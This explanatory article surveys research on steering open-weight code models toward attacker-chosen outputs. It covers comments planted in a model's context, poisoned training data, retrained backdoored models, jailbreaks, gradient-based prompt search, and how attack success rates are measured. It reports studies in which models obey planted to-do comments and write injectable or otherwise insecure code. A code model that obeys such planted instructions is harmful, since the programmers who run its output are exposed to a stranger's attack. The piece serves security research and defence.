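# How easily open-weight code models can be steered toward outputs an attacker has chosen

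## What does it mean to steer a code model toward a chosen output?

A code language model is a language model trained or used to write and complete program code. Such models suggest the next lines while a programmer types, answer requests in a chat window, and drive agents that edit whole repositories. Steering is any intervention that makes a particular output, the target, more likely. The programmer can steer the model, but so can someone who wrote a file that ends up in its input, supplied some of its training data, or altered the model itself. The programmer may then run code that a stranger chose.

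Much of the research on this problem uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, inspect and retrain because their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. Well-known open-weight code models include StarCoder, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, released in 2023 and 2024.

### How a code model produces code

Before the model runs, a small program cuts the text into tokens: short words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, runs of spaces. The model takes the sequence of tokens so far and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

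P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation. For an input x, the probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, each chosen token becomes part of the input for predicting the next, so once the output imports a library, later calls to that library become much more likely.

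Developers teach a model these probabilities by having it predict the next token across a large body of code. Many also train it to fill gaps. They cut a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, and the model has to reproduce the middle from the other two parts. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that learning to fill gaps lets Code Llama complete code at the cursor in an editor without further training.

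A model with only this training is a base model. To get an instruction-tuned model, developers train it further on pairs of requests and suitable responses. At that stage they also introduce a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the request and the answer. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The tuned versions tended to do better when the task came with structured guidance in plain language, but worse at filling gaps, where they tended to add surrounding code that nobody had requested. The choice of a base or tuned model, and of a completion or chat request, therefore affects a study's results even without an attacker.

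The context window is all the text that a model takes in at once. In a coding assistant, it can hold the open file, imported modules, pasted snippets, retrieved examples and the comments in all of these. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide this window into a region D that the developer wrote and a region U of outside material. The model π samples its completion from π(· | D ∪ U), and D ∪ U does not show which region a sentence came from unless some external mechanism marks the boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the same problem, that data and instructions share one channel. It compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, where a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. A chat template does not remove the problem by itself, because an outside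 file that the assistant pastes into the user's request sits inside the markers for that request.

### What open weights add

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use "open-weight" only for models whose parameters are public. They point out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so calling them "open source" usually overstates how open they are. They also stress that a company can open a closed model later but can't recall weights that people have already copied.

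The parameters are most useful to an attacker for computing the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input would change the probability of the target. An automatic search can follow the gradient, whereas a person with only the inputs and outputs would have to guess. Researchers call an attack that uses the parameters white-box and one that uses only inputs and outputs black-box. An attacker with the parameters can also retrain the model, or run it and alter its internal values partway through a computation. The original developer can't see any of this and, as Tse and colleagues observe, can neither monitor use nor push a repair to every copy.

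Text that an attacker optimises on one model sometimes works on another. In NIST's assessment, this makes open-weight models a practical place to prepare attacks on closed systems that outsiders can only query. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *TPIA*, built their attack text on local open models and then used it against two commercial coding assistants, CodeGeeX and GitHub Copilot.

Tse and colleagues argue that retraining and serving the largest open models takes so much hardware and skill that the risk comes mostly from well-resourced actors. That is less reassuring for the smaller models in this literature. Munir and colleagues tested models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used open models of 2 to 7 billion. A single good graphics card can run models of these sizes.

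Researchers also benefit from access to the weights. Munir and colleagues used only open-weight models so that they could release the exact checkpoints (saved versions of the parameters), prompts and outputs. With greedy decoding, another group can rerun the experiment step by step, whereas a company can change a hosted model from one week to the next. Open weights usually don't let researchers reconstruct the training, however. They can establish that a model favours a certain library, but without the training data they will find it hard to say which files caused this.

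### A harmless example

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that loads a table from a file and returns the average of each column. Several libraries can do this, including the very widely used pandas and the newer polars. The user's project imports a helper file containing a comment that recommends polars for tabular data. The assistant puts the helper file into the context window along with the request.

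The comment doesn't execute, but it is part of x in the formula above, so it can change every probability that follows. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the model reaches the library's name, it gives pandas 0.90 and polars 0.04 without the comment, and pandas 0.35 and polars 0.60 with it. The comment raises the odds of polars from 1:24 to 3:2, a factor of 36, so the score for polars rises by ln 36, or about 3.6, relative to everything else. With the comment, a user would get polars about 60% of the time if the assistant samples, and every time if it uses greedy decoding.

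A weaker comment might raise the probability of polars only to 0.40 and leave pandas at 0.55. Sampling would then produce polars ten times as often as before, but greedy decoding would still produce pandas every time. The same comment can therefore have a large effect on the output or none, depending on how the software picks tokens.

The baseline rate of 0.04 differs from library to library. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites Twist and colleagues, who found systematic preferences for certain languages and libraries in generated code, and Gu and colleagues, who argue that models favor widely adopted libraries and overlook equivalent ones. Models also have many chances to choose a library. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), a study of six models on Python questions from Stack Overflow, third-party libraries made up between 51.9% and 58.6% of the imports.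 A user who sees polars in the result can tell whether it came from the comment or the model's existing preference only by comparing results with and without the comment.

If a colleague wrote the comment in this example to record a project convention, the assistant behaved as it should. An attacker exploits the same sensitivity to context that makes the tool useful, so making models ignore comments is a poor remedy.

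### What the attacker may want

The most demanding goal is to make the model write an exact string at a given place. Yang and colleagues define this goal by a target position and a target code, and count the attack as successful when the model's output has the target code directly after the target position. In one of their cases, the target position is the call that sets up DES, an old cipher, and the target code is the argument that selects ECB, a mode that is easy to break. In the library example, the target position would be the word "import" and the target code would be "polars". A program can check such a target by comparing strings.

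An attacker may be less particular and want any code with a certain type of weakness, such as SQL injection. The target is then a CWE class, one of the numbered types in the public Common Weakness Enumeration. Thousands of different strings would satisfy it, so the attacker needs less precision, but someone has to judge whether a given output qualifies. Munir and colleagues describe their attacker's aim as a CWE class but count any weakness of medium severity or above, because the classes overlap and a model may produce the intended weakness through a different function from the one planned in the scenario. Their count can therefore include weaknesses outside the chosen class.

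A third type of target is a named package. The harm comes when the user installs and runs whatever the owner of that name has published, so the name's position in the file hardly matters. This works the same way as the polars example, except that the publisher is hostile.

Finally, an attacker may only want worse code. Yang and colleagues describe earlier attacks of this sort, which rename functions and variables in the input so that the model's output scores lower on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to reference code. Code can be worse in several ways, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, assesses correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately instead of combining them into one score. Worse code is also the hardest goal to attribute to an attacker, since models write poor code without any interference. Kadam cites findings that about 40% of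 1,689 programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive scenarios were vulnerable, and that on BaxBench, a set of back-end programming tasks, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. A single vulnerable output is therefore weak evidence of steering, much weaker than a rate of vulnerable outputs well above the baseline.

### Who the attacker may be

The attacker with the least access writes a file that enters the context window. This person controls only a fragment of U and may not know which model the victim uses. According to Munir and colleagues, the text can arrive in a forum answer that the developer copies, a comment in a library, a commit to a shared repository, or the output of another tool. The attack can still spread widely, because one popular package can have more than 100,000 dependents. An ordinary supply-chain attack puts malicious code in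 the file, where a scanner may catch it, whereas here the file contains only a comment and the victim's assistant writes the harmful code. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in material that the model takes in but the user did not write.

A supplier of training data acts much earlier, and controls some of the examples a model learns from but not what users later type. This is possible because developers collect huge amounts of code and text from public sources. NIST describes one method that works when publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, as some do. An attacker can buy domains on that list and replace the content they serve. If such an attacker wanted the model to use polars everywhere, they wouldn't need a comment at the time of the request, because the preference would already be in the model's parameters.

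Someone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and upload the result for others to use. That person controls all of the model's parameters but not the prompt. Further training may not remove the change. NIST cites research in which backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, survived fine-tuning by downstream users. Tse and colleagues add that a single modified model can reach many people once it circulates.

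The operator runs the model for others, for example by hosting a coding assistant. The operator sets the system prompt and the decoding rule, and can write the first words of the answer and change the model's internal state as it runs. An intruder on the host's servers would have the same powers. Either could also edit the finished code before the user sees it, so experiments that assume this level of access are more useful for understanding how models work than for identifying new dangers to users, unless someone with less control could produce the same effect.

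### When the user asks for malware

In all of these cases, the user acts in good faith and is the one harmed. Much of the published work on "malicious code generation" is instead about users who ask the model for a harmful program. NIST distinguishes the two cases by who the attacker is. The attacker is the system's primary user in a direct prompting attack and a third party in an indirect injection, where the user is often the victim.

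Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, wrote 320 open requests for malware, such as keyloggers and ransomware, and put them to 29 models. The models refused 60.93% of the requests on average, and 39.92% when the researchers disguised them with 11 jailbreak methods, which are techniques for getting around a model's training to refuse. Refusal is the right defence against open requests, so a higher rate is better, but the measured rate can depend heavily on which model judges the responses. For CodeGen-Multi, a base model with 350 million parameters, one judging model counted 43% of the responses as refusals and another counted 81%. A model that small often fails to produce anything usable, and the judges probably differed on whether to count those failures as refusals.

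When the user is unsuspecting, the assistant should write the requested function and treat the planted sentence as data. The request for a function that averages columns is legitimate, so refusing it would fail the user without improving safety. Training to refuse helps little here because, as Munir and colleagues argue, insecure code looks like ordinary code and offers no obvious cue for refusal. In their example, on 15 July 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let user input set administrative attributes, but wrote the same thing when the request took the form of a to-do comment in a completion task. This is one hand-picked case from outside their measured set, but it suggests why a model's refusal rate on malware is a poor guide to how easily a third party can steer it.

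### Three routes to the target

A code model can be steered by changing its input text, its parameters or its internal state. Changing the text is the method available to the most people. They can add a plain instruction in a comment, or a string optimised by a search procedure, without altering the model. Training on poisoned examples or deliberately retraining the model changes its parameters, and the effect either persists across every later prompt or appears only when triggered. Activation steering adds a vector to the values the model computes while it runs, which shifts the output without changing the prompt or the stored parameters. Prefilling, in which someone writes the first words of the answer for the model to continue, is technically a change of text, but it usually requires the same kind of control over the running model as activation steering.

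## How is susceptibility measured?

Researchers measure all of these attacks by running the model many times and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which tasks the attacker cares about, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and the model's settings. If two studies differ on any of these, comparing their rates is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

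The targeted generation rate is stricter. It is the share of outputs that contain the exact target, such as an import of polars. For n outputs y₁ … yₙ and a target t:

TGR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ contains t]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. Work on named packages uses a version of this measure called the targeted hallucination rate.

The baseline rate is how often the same output appears without an attack. The comment in the earlier example raised imports of polars from 4% to 60%, which is a large effect. If the baseline had been 58%, the same 60% would have shown almost no effect.

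For insecure code, the baseline can be high. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, measured it on 17 short Python tasks from *Asleep at the Keyboard*, a benchmark published in 2022. A naive solution to each task can contain a particular weakness that the task doesn't ask for. The researchers drew 25 completions per task from each of 15 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and checked them with CodeQL, a static analyser, which looks for weaknesses in code without running it. The share of valid completions with the weakness ranged from 10.4% for CodeGemma-7B-Instruct (2024) to 37.4% for CodeLlama-70B-Instruct (2024). A 30% success rate for an attack on these tasks might therefore be no higher than the model's rate without the attack.

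The baseline also depends heavily on the tasks. Munir and colleagues found weaknesses in only 1.7% to 5.1% of completions on ordinary Python tasks. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks that target dangerous types of weakness. Between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs from its three models failed at least one security test, again without an attacker.

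### Difference and ratio

Munir and colleagues compare the attack rate with the baseline in two ways. They set v to 1 for a completion with at least one weakness of medium severity or above, and to 0 otherwise. The vulnerable-output rate (VR) over N completions is:

VR = (1/N) · Σᵢ vᵢ

They compute this rate with a planted malicious instruction (M) and on benign tasks (B). The malicious susceptibility shift (MSS) is the difference between the two rates, and the relative susceptibility ratio (RSR) is the attack rate as a multiple of the baseline:

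MSS = VR_M − VR_B

RSR = VR_M / VR_B

The table applies the formulas to two instruction-tuned models, Granite-4.0-H-Micro (3 billion parameters, 2025) and CodeLlama-13B (2023). The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Benign tasks | Planted instruction | MSS | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 12 of 700 (1.7%) | 589 of 700 (84.1%) | 82.4 points | 49.1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20 of 700 (2.9%) | 543 of 700 (77.6%) | 74.7 points | 27.1 |

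A model can get a worse ratio simply by writing safer code on ordinary tasks. Granite's ratio is almost twice CodeLlama's, mostly because CodeLlama's baseline is 1.67 times as high as Granite's. Granite's attack rate is only 1.08 times as high as CodeLlama's. If Granite had written eight more vulnerable completions on the benign tasks, its ratio would have dropped from 49 to 29 with no change in its behaviour under attack. The base version of the same Granite model went from 4.4% to 92.3%, which is a larger difference (87.9 points) but a ratio of only 20.8.

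The ratio also has a ceiling of 1/VR_B, because no attack rate can exceed 100%. With a baseline of 37.4%, even an attack that always worked would have a ratio of 2.7. Munir and colleagues also report Cohen's h, which compares two proportions after an arcsine transformation:

h = 2·arcsin(√VR_M) − 2·arcsin(√VR_B)

It comes to 2.06 for Granite and 1.82 for CodeLlama, so the two models look much more alike than their ratios suggest.

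Neither the difference nor the ratio isolates the effect of the planted instruction in this experiment, because every attack task passes user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the benign tasks offer little opportunity for a weakness. As a rough guide, CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, a larger relative of CodeLlama-13B, produced vulnerable code 26.4% of the time on Vallez and colleagues' tasks. If CodeLlama-13B had a similar baseline on the attack tasks, its difference would be about 51 points and its ratio about 2.9 rather than 27. That would still be a large effect. Running the model on the same files with the comment removed or replaced by a harmless one would give a better baseline.

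### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

An attack success rate describes one attack or set of attacks. It doesn't tell us which outputs someone could obtain with the best possible prompt. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, approached this problem through control theory, the study of how an input signal can drive a machine into a desired state. They take a text x₀ that the prompt writer can't change and put a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable if at least one such prompt makes the model produce it with greedy decoding. The reachable set contains all such outputs:

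R_k(x₀) = { y : there is a u with |u| ≤ k such that the model outputs y after u + x₀ }

To turn this into a measurement, they use a dataset D of pairs, each made up of a fixed text and a desired output. A model is k-ε controllable on D if, for a pair (x₀, y) drawn from D:

Pr[ y ∉ R_k(x₀) ] ≤ ε

Prompts of up to k tokens can reach all but at most a share ε of the desired outputs. If both k and ε are small, short prompts give a lot of control.

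The experiments used three general language models from 2023 (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b) and passages from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The desired output was always a single token. For prompts of 1 to 3 tokens, the researchers built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeping the best. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used the gradient to find promising token replacements. The table shows the share of targets they reached with prompts of at most 10 tokens.

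| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not measured | not measured |

For Falcon-7b with k = 10, ε is about 0.03 on the first set of targets and 0.54 on the last. The first set used 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b, while the last used only 616. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely one. The target's original probability was also a poor predictor of the prompt length needed, so a low baseline rate doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't reach an output.

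These percentages are lower bounds, since the search may have missed a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what control tokens can do, but only for a single self-attention layer, the part of the model where tokens exchange information. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from the desired one, no k control tokens of bounded size can correct it. The threshold rises in proportion to k.

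For code, the figures are closer to a worst case than to what a real attacker would be likely to achieve. The researchers had the parameters and ran a separate search for every pair, whereas someone who plants a comment in a library rarely knows what else will be in the context window. But a line of code usually takes several tokens, and the experiments did not test whether a short prompt can control them all.

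### Specific targets and any misbehaviour

If the target is itself a form of misbehaviour, every output that contains it also counts as misbehaviour in general. The targeted rate therefore can't exceed the general rate:

P(target) ≤ P(any misbehaviour)

The gap between how often a model gives any wrong answer and how often it gives the one the attacker chose depends on the attack. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) measured both rates on one-digit addition, where a program can easily check the answer. They asked one model to invent an argument for a false equation such as 2 + 2 = 5, choosing the size of the error at random between 1 and 10 for each question. They then inserted the argument into the question they put to another model. That model's answer counted as the chosen one only if it matched the wrong answer the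 argument supported.

Across 1,000 attacks on PaLM 2 models, the rate of wrong answers nearly equaled the rate of answers with the error the attacker intended. For some attacks, including one written as step-by-step reasoning, every wrong answer was the intended one. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the intended error was larger, and bigger models didn't appear more robust.

The result shows that steering a model to a specific error can be almost as easy as causing any error, but there are reasons to expect a wider gap in code. Models rarely get one-digit sums wrong unprompted, and each argument led to a single wrong answer, so a model that accepted the argument would usually give that answer. A code model writes many kinds of insecure code without an attacker, which would raise the general rate but not the targeted one. PaLM 2 is also a closed model family and not specialised for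 code.

Munir and colleagues' count has the same limitation, since it isn't restricted to the weakness the comment requested. Detection errors aside, Granite's 84.1% is an upper limit on how often it produced that weakness, and the true rate could be much lower. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that reporting both the overall and targeted rates would better reflect the attacker's goal.

### Judging whether an attack succeeded

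Exact match is the simplest method when the target is a fixed string, and it always gives the same count on the same outputs. But it misses other ways of writing the same thing. A search for "import polars" misses "from polars import read_csv", and it also counts the phrase when it appears in a comment. Researchers can avoid both errors by parsing the program and checking whether the code at the right place does the same thing as the target. In the earlier DES example, such a check would have to accept a call that names no mode if the library then defaults to ECB. The check needs a list of equivalents and will miss any form not on it.

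A CWE class has no fixed string to search for, so most studies use static analysers. An analyser's recall is the share of insecure programs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. Lunghi and colleagues tested the analysers Semgrep and Bandit against evidence from running the programs. On SecEvalPlus, the two together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure working programs. On BaxBench, where the researchers attack a running server, 38.6% of the flagged programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (2026) were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all its working programs, so flagged programs were no more likely to be exploitable than working programs overall.

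The choice of analyser can also change the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports security scores of 0.99 from CodeQL, 0.75 from Bandit and 0.65 from Bearer (higher is safer). In a sample of 44 programs, each analyser missed between 12 and 19 vulnerable ones. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on model-written code and found that CodeGuru detected 11 of the 25 most dangerous CWE classes, while CodeQL detected only 4. CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where a manual check of 40 outputs found one false alarm and two missed weaknesses. That study looked for specific weaknesses in a benchmark with manually inspected queries, which was probably easier than a general scan.

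A little algebra shows what such errors do to the two measures of susceptibility. Suppose an analyser flags a share s of insecure programs and a share f of secure ones. If the true rate of insecure programs is p, the measured rate is:

s·p + f·(1 − p)

If s and f stay the same under attack, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 0.70, f is 0.05, and an attack raises the true rate from 2% to 80%. The analyser would then report a rise from 6.3% to 57%. This reduces the difference from 78 points to about 51. The ratio falls proportionally more, from 40 to about 9, because most of the measured baseline consists of false alarms.

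A detector's error rates may also change under attack, for example if it looks for patterns that resemble the weakness in the planted instruction. Munir and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the pattern-based part of their five-part detector. CodeLlama-13B's attack rate then fell from 77.6% to between about 46% and 54%. That is still far above its baseline, but a drop this large means the exact figure depends heavily on the detector.

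A language model can also act as judge. It can recognise weaknesses that nobody has written a rule for, but it can also report ones that don't exist. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* found many such false alarms, including a complaint about logging in a program that did no logging. Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. When Lunghi and colleagues had two experts label the same 50 programs, the experts agreed on only 33, with one considering 30 secure and the other 17. The model judge agreed with each expert on about 73% of the programs, and with both on 84.9% of the programs they had labelled the same way.

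The widest disagreement between judges comes from research on jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports two success rates for an attack that translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a Qwen3-30B model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 responses checked from Vicuna-7B (2023), 31 merely translated the request back into English. The absence of a refusal is an even weaker criterion for steering, because an unsuspecting user's assistant has nothing to refuse.

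Running the program gives the most direct evidence, but a failed exploit may only mean that the program doesn't work. When Lunghi and colleagues fed analyser warnings back to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as it wrote BaxBench programs, the share they could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, largely because the model followed a warning about the network address and made the server unreachable. An attacker gains little from code that the user will throw away, so a count of successful attacks should include only programs that work.

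### Decoding and repeated attempts

Temperature controls how much sampling varies. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before applying softmax. As T approaches zero, the most probable token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Munir and colleagues used greedy decoding with one completion per task, so each task counts as a success or a failure. Vallez and colleagues sampled 25 completions at T = 0.2, which lets them estimate the probability of success for each task. Repeated sampling can reveal weak effects that greedy decoding would hide, such as the effect of the weaker polars comment.

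With repeated attempts, a study also has to choose between the share of successful responses and the share of tasks with at least one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a single attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B (2023) in their original wording, with no jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was zero. With 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, it was 100% by the refusal-phrase count and 50% according to the Qwen3 judge.

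The average success rate alone can't predict this increase. If an attack always works on half of the tasks and never on the rest, its average is 50% no matter how many attempts it gets. An attack that works half the time on every task has the same average, but with 100 attempts per task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once on each. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they raised the temperature on 100 harmful prompts. The average success of a single response stayed mostly flat, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied.

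The share of individual responses that contain the attacker's chosen output is usually the more relevant figure for an attack on an unsuspecting programmer, because the attacker can't ask the victim's assistant 100 times and pick the best result. But an attacker can reach many victims, so even a 1% success rate may be useful to them.

The wording of the user's request also affects the results. Vallez and colleagues gave CodeLlama-34B-Instruct (2023) two paraphrases of a request for a web page that greets the user by name. All 25 completions for one paraphrase, and none of the 25 for the other, were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser. For the first paraphrase, the model set up a template system without automatic escaping of user input, while for the second it used a function from the Flask web framework that escapes input by default.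 Researchers who test only one wording per task can easily mistake an effect of that wording for a property of the model.

### How precise the rates are

A confidence interval shows how much a rate could vary by chance. Munir and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near 0% or 100% and never goes outside that range. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, its ends are:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

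For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With n = 700, Granite's attack rate of 84.1% has an interval from 81.3% to 86.7%, and CodeLlama's 77.6% has one from 74.3% to 80.5%. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the two models on these tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. In a check with 30 tasks, a rate of 83.3% had an interval from 66.4% to 92.7%, so a sample that small can detect only large differences.

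The ratio is less certain than either of these rates. Granite's baseline of 1.7% has an interval from 1.0% to 3.0%, so even if the attack rate were exactly 84.1%, the ratio could be anywhere from 28 to 84.

These intervals apply only to tasks like those in the study, not to other languages or frameworks. They also assume that the trials are independent. That is reasonable for 700 different tasks with one completion each, but 25 completions for each of 17 tasks are not equivalent to 425 separate tasks. If a model handles one task badly, most of the 25 completions for that task will probably share the flaw.

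### Weighting weaknesses by severity

All the rates so far give a minor flaw the same weight as one that hands over the server. Vallez and colleagues propose a measure that takes severity into account, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. They give each CWE class a typical score S from vulnerabilities published in 2025. They then write N rewordings of a request x and calculate its Prompt Exposure (PE) over the original and the rewordings:

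PE(x) = max( 0, log₂[ (1/(N+1)) · Σ_y 2^S(y) · P(y) · R(y) ] )

P(y) is the share of valid completions for wording y that are vulnerable. R(y), between 0 and 1, represents how likely a user is to write the request that way, which the researchers estimate from how predictable the wording is to a reference model. With base 2, halving the probability of vulnerable code lowers the model's score by one point. Cross-site scripting has a typical severity score of 6.4, and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, has 8.8. Since 2^2.4 is about 5.3, a model that always writes code vulnerable to cross-site scripting gets the same score as one that writes unsafe deserialization 19% of the time.

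A model's overall score, its Model Exposure (ME), combines the results for all requests in a test set Θ in the same way:

ME = log₂[ (1/|Θ|) · Σ_x 2^PE(x) ]

Accounting for severity changed the ranking of the seven instruction-tuned models in the case study. CodeLlama-70B-Instruct produced vulnerable code most often, 32% of the time, but had the lowest exposure score, 3.9, because many of its weaknesses were cross-site scripting. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct produced vulnerable code 24% of the time but had the worst score, 4.9.

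The ranking depends on some rough assumptions. Vulnerabilities in the same CWE class can differ greatly in severity, and Vallez and colleagues note that published ones tend to have high scores, so the typical values are probably too high. The choice of base 2 determines how many mild weaknesses count as much as a serious one. Since the score measures the risk from ordinary requests, a high value isn't evidence that a model is easy to steer. To measure steering, a researcher would have to compare exposure with and without the planted instruction.

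## How often do code models carry out insecure instructions in comments and prompts?

The simplest way to steer a code model is to put plain-language instructions in its input. Munir and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models and found vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of completions, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that these models will write an insecure function when the user asks them to complete a comment that describes one. It is much weaker evidence about how they respond to a stray comment the user never mentioned, and studies closer to that situation have mostly found lower rates.

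### Ten models and 700 web handlers

Each attack task was a short, unfinished Python program for Flask. It contained a handler, which is a function that answers one kind of web request. Text from the visitor reached a sensitive operation in the handler, such as a database query. A comment labeled as a to-do, an instruction or a task described the missing code. In one example, the handler read a program's name from the web request, and the comment was an instruction to run that program as an operating-system command. The 700 scenarios covered ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) and unsafe deserialization.

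For the baseline, the models completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Both sets used the same prompt, which told the model to complete every part marked with a to-do comment, delete those comments and return only the finished code. The total included refusals, which counted as vulnerable only if they contained vulnerable code.

Five detectors then checked each completion: the analyser Bandit, a taint analysis that traces whether a visitor's input reaches a sensitive operation, hand-written patterns, a search for exposed passwords and keys, and a small language model, Phi-3, used as a judge. A report of medium severity or above from any one of them was enough to flag the completion. Munir and colleagues also reviewed every completion to confirm that it did the requested task, and ran some of the programs.

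| Model | Type | Parameters | Year | Benign tasks | Attack tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | Base | 7B | 2023 | 3.6% | 77.4% | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-base | Base | 6.7B | 2023 | 4.7% | 87.7% | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-base | Base | 7B | 2024 | 4.6% | 88.4% | 83.8 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base | Base | 3B | 2025 | 4.4% | 92.3% | 87.9 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | Tuned | 3B | 2024 | 5.1% | 88.6% | 83.5 |
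| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | Tuned | 6.7B | 2023 | 3.0% | 85.0% | 82.0 |
| Granite-3B-Code-Instruct | Tuned | 3B | 2024 | 3.7% | 86.7% | 83.0 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Tuned | 3B | 2025 | 1.7% | 84.1% | 82.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Tuned | 13B | 2023 | 2.9% | 77.6% | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Tuned | 7B | 2024 | 3.6% | 84.7% | 81.1 |

Depending on the model, 86.2% to 91.0% of the vulnerable attack completions had at least one weakness that the detectors rated high or critical. SQL injection and cross-site scripting were the most common weaknesses. The detectors also reported classes outside the ten, such as log injection, partly because a single insecure line can belong to several classes. Munir and colleagues don't separately report how often completions contained the specific weakness described in the comment.

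Without the hand-written patterns, the attack rates for CodeLlama-13B and StarCoderBase fall to similar levels, and those for the other eight models fall to about 62% to 79%. Much of the remaining rate comes from completions flagged by Phi-3. Bandit flagged only 21.4% of the vulnerable attack completions and the taint analysis flagged 32.1%. Together, these two conventional tools would give an average attack rate between 27% and 46%, depending on how much their detections overlap. Even the lower figure is about seven times the average rate on the benign tasks with all five detectors.

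### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Because tuning models to follow instructions might also make them obey planted ones more often, Munir and colleagues tested whether tuned and base models obey at similar rates. The base models averaged 86.5% and the tuned models 84.5%. The two groups would count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference fell entirely within ten percentage points in either direction. The interval ran from 5.5 points higher for the tuned models to 9.5 points higher for the base models, so the groups narrowly passed. They failed with a margin of five points. The ten-point margin is also generous, since the highest and lowest of all ten rates are only 15 points apart.

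Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model is more informative. The tuned version was 2.7 points lower than the base version for DeepSeek-Coder, 3.7 points lower for Qwen2.5 and 8.1 points lower for Granite 4.0. The average drop is 4.8 points, more than twice the gap between the group averages, because StarCoderBase lowers the base average and has no tuned version in the study. The interval for Granite's drop was 5.3 to 11.0 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

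However, the tuned models got their official chat templates while the base models got a plain prompt with headings, and this difference in format could account for part of the drop. The base models' high rates still show that a model can pick up this behaviour before any instruction tuning.

### Following the user or the attacker

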